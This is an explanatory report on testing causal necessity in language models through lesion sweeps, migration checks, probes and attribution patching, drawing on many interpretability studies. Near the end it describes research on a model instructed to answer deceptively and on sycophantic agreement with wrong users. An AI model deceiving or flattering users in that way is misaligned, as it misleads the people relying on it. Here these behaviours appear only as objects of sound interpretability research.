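# Lesion sweeps and migration checks as tests of causal necessity in language models

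## What a lesion sweep and a migration check ask

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. An explanation in this field assigns jobs to particular parts of a model. This is a causal claim, because if those parts produce the behaviour, disabling them should damage it. A lesion sweep tests such claims by disabling parts one at a time and measuring the damage to the behaviour. A migration check after a lesion tests whether other parts now do the disabled part's job.

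The word "lesion" comes from neurology. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) gives the reason for borrowing it: brain imaging yields correlations between regions and tasks, whereas damage that consistently produces one deficit points to the damaged region as a cause. Unlike neurologists, experimenters on language models can choose the damage, undo it, and run the intact and damaged models on the same sentence.

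### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for every token position, a long vector of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The stream starts as a code for the token plus a code for its position. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

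$$x_{i+1} = x_i + a_i + m_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, $a_i$ is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_i$ is the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. An attention head moves information between positions by putting weights on the current and earlier tokens and bringing over a transformed mixture of the information there. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a single number. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next.

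Heads, MLP layers and neurons all count as components here because an experimenter can disable each separately. This is easy because the residual stream is a sum, so the experimenter can replace a single term and let the rest of the model run. Later layers then receive an altered stream, so their outputs may change too.

### The running example

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs a task called indirect object identification. In one example, the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that repeats, and outputting the one that remains. In their explanation,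 26 heads carry out this procedure together. Some detect the repeated name, some turn attention away from it, and some, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

Their main score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is positive when the model ranks the right name higher. Across 100,000 prompts, built from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, the mean was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so a difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

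### Lesions, sweeps and migration checks

To lesion a component is to replace its output, while the model runs, with a value that carries no information about the current input. Most papers say "ablation", and Wang and colleagues say "knockout". The replacement varies. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set model parameters to zero, while Wang and colleagues substituted a head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The lesion effect is the behavioural score of the intact model minus the score after the lesion:

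$$E(C) = s(M, D) - s(M_{-C}, D)$$

with $C$ the component, $M$ the model, $M_{-C}$ the same model with $C$ lesioned, $D$ the set of inputs and $s$ the score.

A full unsampled lesion sweep computes this number for every component of a stated kind, one at a time, on every test input. "Full" rules out preselection, because experimenters who lesion only the heads that an earlier measurement flagged cannot find a head that nobody suspected. "Unsampled" means that nobody draws a random subset of components or inputs to save time. A sweep of the heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts takes 144,000 damaged runs, which is manageable. Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, has only 128 heads but 131,072 MLP neurons, so a neuron sweep on the same number of prompts would take 131 million runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the compute needed to intervene on every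 component in turn grows in proportion to the number of components and becomes prohibitive for the largest models.

A migration check tests whether other components take over the function of the lesioned ones. They may do so within the same forward pass, as later layers respond to the altered residual stream, or only after further training. The experimenter looks for components that contribute more to the right answer after the lesion, then lesions those too and checks whether the behaviour breaks down.

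"Full unsampled lesion sweep" and "migration check" are not established terms, and this report uses working definitions for both. Roll and colleagues also use the term "lesion sweep", but their sweep varies the severity of the damage as well as its location. It produced 112,426 scored records from damaged models.

### Three claims in one word

"Causally necessary" can express at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

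The narrowest claim is that the behaviour depends on this component. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, put a number on it for subject-verb agreement, the choice of "is" over "are" after "The key to the cabinet". Write $G$ for the intact model's average preference for the right verb, in log probability, and $G_{-C}$ for the same preference after a lesion. Then

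$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G - G_{-C}}{G}$$

A value of 0 means that the lesion did not weaken the preference, and 1 means that the preference has vanished. Above 1, the damaged model favours the wrong answer. Necessity defined this way is a matter of degree. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, ran the Mary-and-John task on Pythia models and replaced the output of every head, one at a time. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, replacing the most important head's output lowered the logit difference by 2.66. The intact model's logit difference is about 3.79, so the ratio is roughly 0.7. Whether 0.7 counts as "necessary" depends on the chosen threshold, which authors should state.

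A wider claim is that the behaviour depends on a set of components, usually a circuit, meaning a set of components with the connections between them that someone proposes as the cause of one behaviour. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, define both halves of this. A circuit is necessary if removing it from the model removes the behaviour. It is sufficient if it shows the behaviour when added to some minimal network, which may be empty. Neither property brings the other with it. A circuit that alone performs one step of a longer computation is necessary without being sufficient, while a circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere is sufficient without being necessary. (Yao and colleagues use "sufficient" more loosely. Their test swaps in a component's activity from the sentence with "keys" and asks whether the verb follows, with the rest of the model still running. Sufficiency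 below means the stricter property.)

A set of components can be necessary even when none of its members is necessary alone. Wang and colleagues give a toy case in which a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and produces the answer if either one delivers it. Lesioning any single component, or the whole of one circuit, changes nothing, but lesioning both circuits removes the behaviour. A sweep of single components on this model would therefore show zero effect for every component.

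A model can have more than one necessary set of components. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports that in Mamba-2, a non-transformer architecture that also has heads, two measurements picked out two almost disjoint sets of heads, and lesioning either set did damage. A researcher who had run only one of the measurements would have had sound evidence for a circuit, but no grounds for concluding that it was the only one.

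The widest claim is that a kind of computation is necessary, wherever the model carries it out. For the model to answer "Mary", some part of it presumably has to detect that "John" has come up twice, and this could be true even if no particular head is indispensable. Yao and colleagues found that two heads control agreement early in the training of Pythia 1B and a third head controls it later, while accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end. A claim that agreement depends on one of the early heads therefore stops being true during training, even though information about number still has to get from the noun to the verb's position.

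A sweep cannot test this third claim directly, because it disables parts of the model and the claim is about what happens in them. A closer test is to damage a point that every route has to pass through. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the entire residual stream at the second "John", over three layers of the trained 160M model, with random vectors of matching size. The mean logit difference fell from 3.79 to −0.34. Any heads that would have picked up the repetition from that position could no longer do so. This test is less precise, since the replacement also destroys everything else stored there, so Dahiya and Blondin do not claim to have isolated repetition itself.

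### Necessary for which model, inputs and score

All three claims are incomplete until we specify $M$, $D$ and $s$ in the formula for the lesion effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes dependence on measurement as its starting principle, and the figures support this principle.

The effect of a lesion depends on the model and how far it has been trained. The random replacement that severely impairs the trained 160M model helps the same network at step 2,000 of training, moving the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.17. At that stage the network still favours the repeated name, and the state at the second "John" contributes to the error. The effect can also vary widely between fully trained models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that lesioning the five strongest induction heads (heads that help a model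 continue a sequence it has already seen once) removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain that models make on repeated text, depending on the model.

An explanation covers the prompts that researchers studied, so the choice of inputs matters. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary again, GPT-2 small's mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the wrong name had the higher logit 23.4% of the time. The heads that normally attend to the second "John" now also attended to the second "Mary", which the original explanation did not cover. A lesion effect measured on the standard prompts is weak evidence of how much the same head matters on the altered ones.

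The choice of score can change the verdict on a single lesion. Removing Dahiya and Blondin's head from the 160M model eliminates most of the logit difference, but the model still ranks the right name above the wrong one on 78% of prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The measured competence of an intact model also depends on such choices. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small has an accuracy of 79.7% on indirect object identification, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, and the two figures are comparable only if the prompts and scoring match. A coarse score can also miss damage entirely. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* argues that if a model loses nearly half its layers with no drop on a language benchmark, either those layers did nothing for language or the benchmark fails to measure it.

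### Four outcomes

Suppose a proposed explanation of a behaviour is that component $C$ produces it by performing function $F$. A lesion followed by a migration check then has four possible outcomes.

| | Other components now perform $F$ | No other component found performing $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour falls | The intact model relied on $C$, but $C$ is replaceable, in part or after retraining. | Best case for the explanation: the behaviour depends on $C$, provided the damage is specific. |
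| Behaviour holds | $C$ is not necessary. It may still have done the work in the intact model, and $F$ may still be necessary. | Evidence against the explanation: $C$ probably did nothing that this score detects. |

The top row needs careful interpretation. A fall in the score might reflect general damage, so experimenters compare it with a matched control, a lesion of other components alike in number, layer or size. Recovery after a fall could mean that another component has taken over the function, or that the initial fall overstated the lesioned component's role. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a song region disrupted singing at once, while permanent lesions of it caused a deficit that later went away. They attribute this to sudden silencing upsetting the circuits downstream, so that the immediate deficit overstates what the region itself does.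 To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters have to check whether another component now performs the function.

The bottom row is where a migration check changes the conclusion most. Let $c$ be what the component contributed in the intact run and $r$ the extra that other components contribute once it is gone. If contributions roughly add up, the lesion effect is

$$E = c - r$$

With no migration, $r$ is zero, so a null effect means that $c$ was zero and the explanation named a component that contributed nothing. With migration, $c$ may have been large and cancelled by an equally large $r$. The null effect then shows that the behaviour can occur without $C$, but not whether $C$ was producing it before the lesion. In the running example, lesioning all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5% because other heads took over. *HydraHead* (2026) concludes more generally that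 single-head lesions underestimate the contribution of any head with a backup.

The subtraction fails for the toy model with two parallel circuits. The second circuit was already producing the answer before the lesion, so the effect is zero even though no component's contribution grows afterwards. A migration check therefore has to cover components that already performed $F$ before the lesion as well as those that started afterwards.

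If every null result can be explained by saying that something else took over, no lesion can count against any explanation. A claim of compensation therefore needs its own evidence: named components that perform the function, and a joint lesion that impairs the behaviour. Hu and colleagues describe an example in mice, whose motor-planning area has a half in each hemisphere. After researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern quickly recovered; after they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the planning period ended. A joint lesion can also provide evidence against compensation. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, warns that intervening on a single layer may miss information that many layers hold in duplicate. Its one direct check, on two layers together, found evidence against strong compensation,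 though only for one pairing of attributes (age with political party).

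## Evidence from reading activations without changing them

Recording activations takes much less computation than a lesion sweep, because one run of the undamaged model produces every attention weight, neuron output and residual-stream state. Researchers look through these recordings for regularities, such as a head that always attends to the same kind of token, a direction in the residual stream that tracks a grammatical property, or a group of heads that are active on the same inputs. These regularities are correlations, and a component can show one while the behaviour depends on something else.

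### Attention patterns

An attention head sets its weights by comparing a vector for the current position (the query) with vectors for that position and all earlier ones (the keys). The weights are positive and sum to 1. To inspect a head, researchers run the model on many texts and average the weight the head puts on a chosen position, such as the previous token. They also need a baseline for this average. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) divides the average by the weight on other positions and assigns the head to a class, such as "previous-token head", when this ratio, called selectivity, is at least 30.

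High selectivity shows where a head takes information from, but not what it copies or whether later layers use the result. Some strong attention patterns also have little to do with the sentence. For example, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that models often put excessive weight on the first token.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example of attention that does not track behaviour. It compares runs in which a model followed an instruction not to use a certain word with runs in which it failed. The average attention weight on the forbidden word was 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures, and the weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These figures average over all heads, so they could hide differences in a few heads.

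### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They worked mainly with text classifiers built on LSTMs, a recurrent architecture older than the transformer. In these classifiers, a single attention layer weights the words of a text before the model classifies it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, summarise the case against treating attention as an explanation before replying to it. Attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. Researchers could also easily find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction, either by shuffling the learned weights or by searching for distant alternatives. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) erased inputs to the attention layer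 itself and found that the weights were only noisy predictors of which inputs mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the first result convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The search for alternatives let the weights vary freely and chose new ones separately for each text, although a trained part of the model normally computes them. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens and the classifier outputs one number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same output. The learned weights may still have produced the model's original prediction. Similarly, in the toy model with two parallel circuits, the fact that the second circuit can produce the answer is not evidence that the first was unused.

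They also trained classifiers with the attention weights fixed to be equal. On a news-topic task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They wrote of the news data that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Since the classifiers learned with equal weights from the start, this experiment shows whether the task requires learned attention, not whether a classifier that has learned attention relies on it.

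Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that the dispute led to a distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it fits human intuition, as when a sentiment classifier attends to emotional words, and faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model. In their account, the dispute moved researchers from visualising heads to ablating them.

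### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on another model's activations. The researcher picks a property with known labels, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, runs the model on labelled sentences, and saves the residual-stream vector $h$ at one layer and position. The usual probe is then a logistic regression,

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Training changes only the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$, never the language model, and the researcher scores the probe on sentences it has not seen. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which probes for which of two events causes the other, adds two precautions. A question and its reversed version always fall on the same side of the split between training and test data, and a probe trained on shuffled labels gives a baseline.

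High probe accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers compare it with a probe trained on random labels for the same words. Even a probe that passes this control may pick up information that the model does not use. The models in *Causal Tongue-Tie* encode causal direction, but their Yes/No answers do not reflect it.

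In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the activations and measured the change in behaviour. This turns probing into a lesion experiment on a direction in the residual stream rather than on a component.

### A task in which every variable is known

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran this kind of experiment on balanced brackets. In the string ([{}]), the depth (the number of open brackets) after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and it determines which closing bracket may come next. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the nesting tree. The models had two layers with one head each. When a closing bracket was at least ten positions from its opener, they predicted it with 98.2% to 100% accuracy.

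All three variables were decodable. The correlation between probe output and true value was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. No probe was necessary for the stack top, since the second layer's head put at least 98% of its weight on the right bracket, compared with about 1.3% under uniform attention. Sharma and colleagues then removed the probes' directions from the stream, and separately blocked the head from attending to the stack top. The table gives the change in accuracy for distance and the stack top.

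| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Random control of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | −0.000 | −0.197 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| Remove 16 distance directions | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| Block attention to the stack top | −0.967 | −0.014 |

The lesion result for attention is very clear. The null result for distance is weaker evidence because distance was barely decodable, and the probe had a higher squared error than always guessing the mean. The null result for depth is stronger evidence because a probe could explain 71% to 89% of the variance in depth in harder versions of the task, yet removing the depth directions did not hurt performance.

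The models may still use this information. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe-aligned directions from the head's queries and keys instead of the stream, the head's attention weight on the stack top fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The attention step therefore seems to use the same geometry that appeared unused in the stream. The difference may be due to location, because they trained the probes on the output of the last block. The head has already selected a bracket by then, so a lesion there would be too late to affect the selection.

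The necessary attention step also varied between training runs. One bracket model solved the task with the head in its first layer instead of the one in its second. On a subject-verb agreement task with template sentences, three of four models fell to chance when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer. The fourth failed only when they blocked it in both layers.

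### When removing a direction does not remove the information

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-coordinate example to explain a further weakness of a null result after removing a probe's direction. Suppose a layer stores a binary value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Removing the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one reads $y$ from the second coordinate without loss. If later layers use the second copy, the model's behaviour does not change, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model did not need $y$. If they use the first, the behaviour fails even though the layer still contains $y$.

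Jiang trained small models on three tasks, including parity (whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s), and found that a probe refitted after a direction was removed regained its original accuracy in every case checked. The remedy is to remove a direction, refit the probe, remove the new direction, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or the budget runs out. On parity and a task of composing permutations, removing single directions had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing all the directions found by the repeated procedure eliminated between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random sets of the same size eliminated at most 3.9%.

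Jiang also tested bracket depth. Removing 32 directions eliminated 83% of a transformer's above-chance accuracy, compared with 4% for random directions. This is compatible with the bracket study by Sharma and colleagues, because Jiang's models were trained to output the depth itself and so could not do without it, while Sharma and colleagues' models only had to name the next bracket. Jiang's method still applies to their study, whose null result for depth would be stronger if a refitted probe could no longer find depth in the damaged stream.

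Information can pass this stricter test and still be unnecessary. In one of Jiang's parity models, removing 23 directions left a newly trained probe at 51.4% accuracy (chance is 50%), but the model solved the task as well as before. Either the model no longer needed parity at that layer, or it stored parity in a form that no linear probe can detect.

Probe accuracy also poorly predicts where a lesion will do the most damage. After Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M on bracket depth, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction reduced the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30.2 points.

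The mismatch appears in larger models too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model, when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Some of the features most aligned with the probe also ranked high on a gradient-based estimate of their influence on the answer. Ablating 16 of these shared features flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for 16 random features. The shared features were selected using an estimate of the effect that ablation measures, so their larger effect is unsurprising. When the researchers chose features on one half of the data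 and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. Still, most of the features best aligned with the probe were not those to which the answer was most sensitive.

### Components that activate together

Grouping components by their joint activity requires less guessing about what to look for than the previous two methods. Xu runs a model on 2,000 texts and records, for each head and text, the largest attention weight the head gives to any token. A head counts as "on" for the half of the texts where this number is above the head's median. A regression then predicts each head's state from the states of all the others, and a clustering algorithm groups heads with strong mutual links. The procedure still relies on some prior guesses, because Xu uses known attention classes such as "previous-token" to choose the number of clusters and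 the candidate to test.

Xu lists three reasons why heads might be on together. They may perform a function jointly. They may respond to the same upstream signal while adding little to the output. Or they may all add a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels, in which case removing them could even help. The clusters look the same in all three cases, so Xu adds what the paper calls a closure test. It sets the outputs of the cluster's heads to zero and compares the damage with that from five random sets of equally many heads:

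$$z = \frac{\Delta_{\text{cluster}} - \text{mean}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}{\text{sd}(\Delta_{\text{random}})}$$

$\Delta$ is the change in a score such as accuracy or prediction loss. A large $z$ does not always mean a large effect, because five random sets sometimes give nearly identical results, which makes the denominator tiny. In OLMo 1B, an open model similar in size to Pythia 1B, one cluster raised the loss by 1.44 with a $z$ of 36, while another raised it by 1.85 with a $z$ of only 1.8.

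All four clusters from OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B passed, one of them weakly. Ablating ten heads of OLMo 1B cut accuracy on natural text from 27.8% to 10.4%. A fifth cluster, from OLMoE, failed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of many MLP blocks. After Xu sorted the texts by their routing, the clusters matched known head types far better than after random sorting. But ablating the chosen 22 heads improved the model's predictions, and improved them more on other texts than on those where Xu had found the cluster. The heads were therefore not a circuit for those texts, even though the correlation was statistically real.

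### Patterns and functions that come apart during training

Xu also took heads with a clear attention pattern in the finished model and ablated them at earlier stages of training. At those stages, a head's attention pattern did not reliably show whether ablating it would hurt performance. At step 1,000, OLMo 1B's future first-token heads had a selectivity of 0.6, meaning they attended to the first token less than to the baseline positions. Ablating them still reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than the random controls did. In Pythia 1B at step 512, the previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74, well above the threshold of 30, but ablating them lowered the loss and did not reduce accuracy.

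The Pythia result is straightforward evidence that a sharp pattern can exist in heads that the model's predictions do not depend on. The OLMo result is less straightforward because it rests on accuracy. On prediction loss, lesioning the same heads was only 0.4 standard deviations worse than lesioning the controls. The test also shows only that the model depends on these heads at step 1,000, when they might be doing a different job from the one they take up once the pattern forms. Pythia 1B at step 1,000 gives a less extreme version of the same finding, with a selectivity of 3.1 and damage on both measures.

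OLMoE shows a third kind of mismatch. Between 419 and 838 billion training tokens, the selectivity of its first-token heads rose from 29.6 to 187, but the effect of ablating them on accuracy barely changed, from −6.1 to −5.8 standard deviations. Someone looking only at the attention pattern would have seen a large change, even though the model depended on these heads about as much as before.

### Why researchers still start with observation

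A lesion can show that a head matters without showing what it does. Wang and colleagues could call certain heads "name movers" because they had seen where those heads attend and what they copy. Hypotheses about what a head does usually come from inspecting activations.

Observation also narrows the search for components to test by intervention. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 100 with the highest estimated influence on the answer. That overlap is about twenty times what chance would give, but too small for alignment with the probe to prove that a feature influences the answer. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses observation to choose which attention heads to test. It trains a classifier to tell correct from incorrect outputs by their attention patterns, ranks heads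 by their importance to the classifier, and then zeroes up to 800 of them and, for comparison, equally many random heads.

The shortlist's usefulness depends on the correlation used to build it. Nunez and Stevenson (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, ranked heads by how closely their activity matched human brain recordings on a pattern-completion task. Across 17 models, removing the most brain-like heads did some harm, but much less than removing heads chosen by attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of causal effect.

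Missing a head is a more serious error than selecting one wrongly, because a lesion will expose a wrongly selected head, but a missed head is never tested. Screening OLMo 1B at step 1,000 for first-token attention would have excluded the heads whose removal reduced accuracy much more than the random controls did.

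## Lesioning every component one at a time

A full sweep lesions every head, including those with unremarkable attention patterns, so no head is overlooked. But it requires many more runs and produces many more chance findings.

### The procedure

Before the sweep, the experimenter chooses a model, a list of components, a set of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a score, and a value to put in place of each lesioned output. The sweep then has five steps:

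1. Run the intact model on every prompt and store the scores.
2. Lesion component $i$ and run the damaged model on the same prompts.
3. Subtract prompt by prompt to get the lesion effects $e_{ij} = s(M, x_j) - s(M_{-i}, x_j)$.
4. Record their mean $\bar e_i$ and their standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}_i$.
5. Restore the component and go on to the next one.

Without the restoration in step 5, lesions would pile up, and the tenth measurement would describe a model with ten lesions.

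The standard deviation across prompts is worth recording because very different components can have the same mean effect. Suppose lesioning one head lowers the logit difference by 2 on a tenth of the prompts and does nothing on the rest, while lesioning another lowers it by 0.2 on every prompt. Both means are 0.2, but the standard deviations are 0.6 and 0. The first head may matter only for one sentence template, and an experimenter who recorded only the mean would miss this. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel in the mean. Kramár and colleagues average absolute values across prompts in their estimates to reduce this risk.

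### How many runs a sweep takes

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each. The table gives the size of a sweep for each kind of component. The last two columns show how many components would pass a 5% significance test by chance if none mattered, and how many pairs remain untested when components are lesioned one at a time.

| Component | Number | Damaged runs for 1,000 prompts | Expected false positives | Untested pairs |
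|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 12 | 12,000 | 0.6 | 66 |
| Attention head | 144 | 144,000 | 7.2 | 10,296 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 36.9 million | 1,843 | 679 million |

A neuron sweep therefore takes 256 times as many runs as a head sweep. Storing the intact model's activations saves roughly half the computation, since a lesion in layer 8 leaves layers 1 to 7 unchanged. This saving mostly disappears when the model writes a long answer, because once a word changes, it feeds back into layer 1 and the stored activations no longer apply to the words that follow.

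The number of runs also grows if the experimenter wants to know where in the prompt a component matters. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron at each token position as a separate unit, and each unit would need its own run. This gives 516,096 units for GPT-2 small on a 14-token prompt and 2.7 billion for Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

### What a random sample misses

An obvious way to save time is to lesion a random sample of heads. This works badly when only a few heads matter. If three of the 144 heads matter and the experimenter lesions 30 at random, the chance of missing all three is

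$$\frac{\binom{141}{30}}{\binom{144}{30}} = \frac{114 \cdot 113 \cdot 112}{144 \cdot 143 \cdot 142} \approx 0.49$$

The chance that the sample includes all three heads is under 1%. The sample would need 91 heads for a 95% chance of including at least one of the three, and 142 for a 95% chance of including them all. Since 142 is all but two of the heads, sampling would save almost no work over lesioning every head.

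Sampling prompts is much safer, because a random subset still gives an unbiased estimate of every component's mean effect, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. The main danger is missing a component that matters only on rare inputs. If it matters on 1% of prompts, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of those prompts.

### Chance findings and untested combinations

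Testing every component can produce false positives. If no head matters and the experimenter tests all 144 at the 5% level, about seven will appear to matter by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.035%, keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but makes weak real effects harder to detect. Alternatively, the experimenter can treat the sweep as a first round and repeat the promising lesions on new prompts.

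Statistical significance is also a poor standard here. Zeroing almost any head changes the logits a little, so with enough prompts nearly every head will have a significant effect. Experimenters usually want to know whether the effect is large, which requires choosing a minimum size before looking at the results.

A "full" sweep also covers only single lesions, which is a serious gap because it can miss heads that back each other up. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. Testing every triple on 1,000 prompts would take 487 million runs, and nobody can test all $2^{144}$ possible sets of heads.

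### Estimating lesion effects from gradients

Attribution patching is a way to estimate all the effects at once. Let $a_i$ be a component's output on the prompt of interest and $a_i'$ its output on another prompt that calls for a different answer. Putting $a_i'$ in place of $a_i$ changes the score by approximately

$$\hat I_i = (a_i' - a_i)^\top \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_i}$$

The gradient on the right is the change in the score per small change in the component's output. Multiplying it by the actual change in output estimates the total change in the score, assuming that the rate stays constant. One forward pass on each of the two prompts and a single backward pass give an estimate for every component. Lesioning each neuron in GPT-2 small separately would take 36,864 runs for the same pair of prompts.

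The estimate fails where a straight line is a bad approximation. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways in which it misses important components:

- **Saturated attention.** When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change to its query or key hardly moves the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change could still send the attention elsewhere.
- **Cancellation.** A component can raise the score directly and lower it through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect −0.90, the true total is 0.10. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives a total of 0.01, ten times too small.

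Their improved method, AtP*, has a fix for each problem. For queries and keys, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line approximation only for the steps after that. For cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, because blocking the right layer stops the two effects from cancelling. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The second fix needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

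After estimating each component's effect, the researchers ranked the components and measured the true effects of those at the top. To check for important components ranked lower, they replaced the outputs of random subsets of the rest. For each component, they compared the subsets that contained it with those that did not. This comparison gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any missed effect. Random sampling is therefore more useful for checking a shortlist than for making one. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up, so it would be misleading for a model with two parallel circuits.

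In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative that Kramár and colleagues tried. The improved version reduced false negatives further. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on prompts built to isolate one task, so it probably does not depend on carefully constructed prompts. This evidence comes from only a few prompts, because checking the estimates requires running the compute-heavy sweep that they are meant to replace.

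### Shortlists after a full sweep

A study can also begin by testing every component, then test only some of them in later stages. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two. They zeroed every candidate head in turn, between 128 and 1,152 per model, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer's first token. They ran a second test on only the top 50 heads, swapping head outputs between the retrieval question and a different question about the same record. They then kept the 20 best heads among those whose removal hurt retrieval more than it hurt three control tasks.

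A fixed cut-off of 50 keeps 39% of the candidates in the model with 128, but only 4% in the model with 1,152. It also excludes heads with small individual effects from the second test.

As a cross-check, Kadir and colleagues built a second set greedily, starting with no lesions and repeatedly removing whichever head caused the largest further drop. This set shared only three to five of the first set's 20 heads, yet lesioning it was equally damaging. Some of the difference between the sets is expected, because the first procedure favoured heads that also transfer the answer when inserted into another prompt, while the second selected heads only by damage. Still, the second set is good evidence that the first 20 heads are not the only ones responsible for retrieval.

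The greedy search can in principle identify important heads that seem unimportant when lesioned alone. In this study, however, it chose only from the 30 heads with the largest single-lesion effects, so it would have missed two heads that fully compensate for each other. Although the first sweep was complete, both searches depended on what single lesions could detect.

### A sweep of heads for sycophancy

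In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They gave 948 descriptions of social pressure to Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model with nine billion parameters. The model responded to each description as four characters: one who agrees out of warmth, one who flatters to win approval, one who avoids conflict, and a neutral one.

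The researchers then lesioned 96 of the model's 672 heads one at a time, covering every head in six layers. They picked layers from the middle onwards because representations of high-level behaviour typically emerge there. The sweep left the other six-sevenths of the heads untested.

Its most useful result is that the effects of lesioning heads did not match their attention patterns. Head 12 in layer 26 redirected its attention more than any other head when the model played a sycophantic character, but removing it barely changed the output. The researchers had also expected two heads in layer 30 to serve particular kinds of sycophancy, but lesioning either had almost no effect. Head 7 in layer 30, by contrast, did not look unusual on any of six measures, five based on attention and one on the size of the head's output, but it stood out when the researchers zeroed it.

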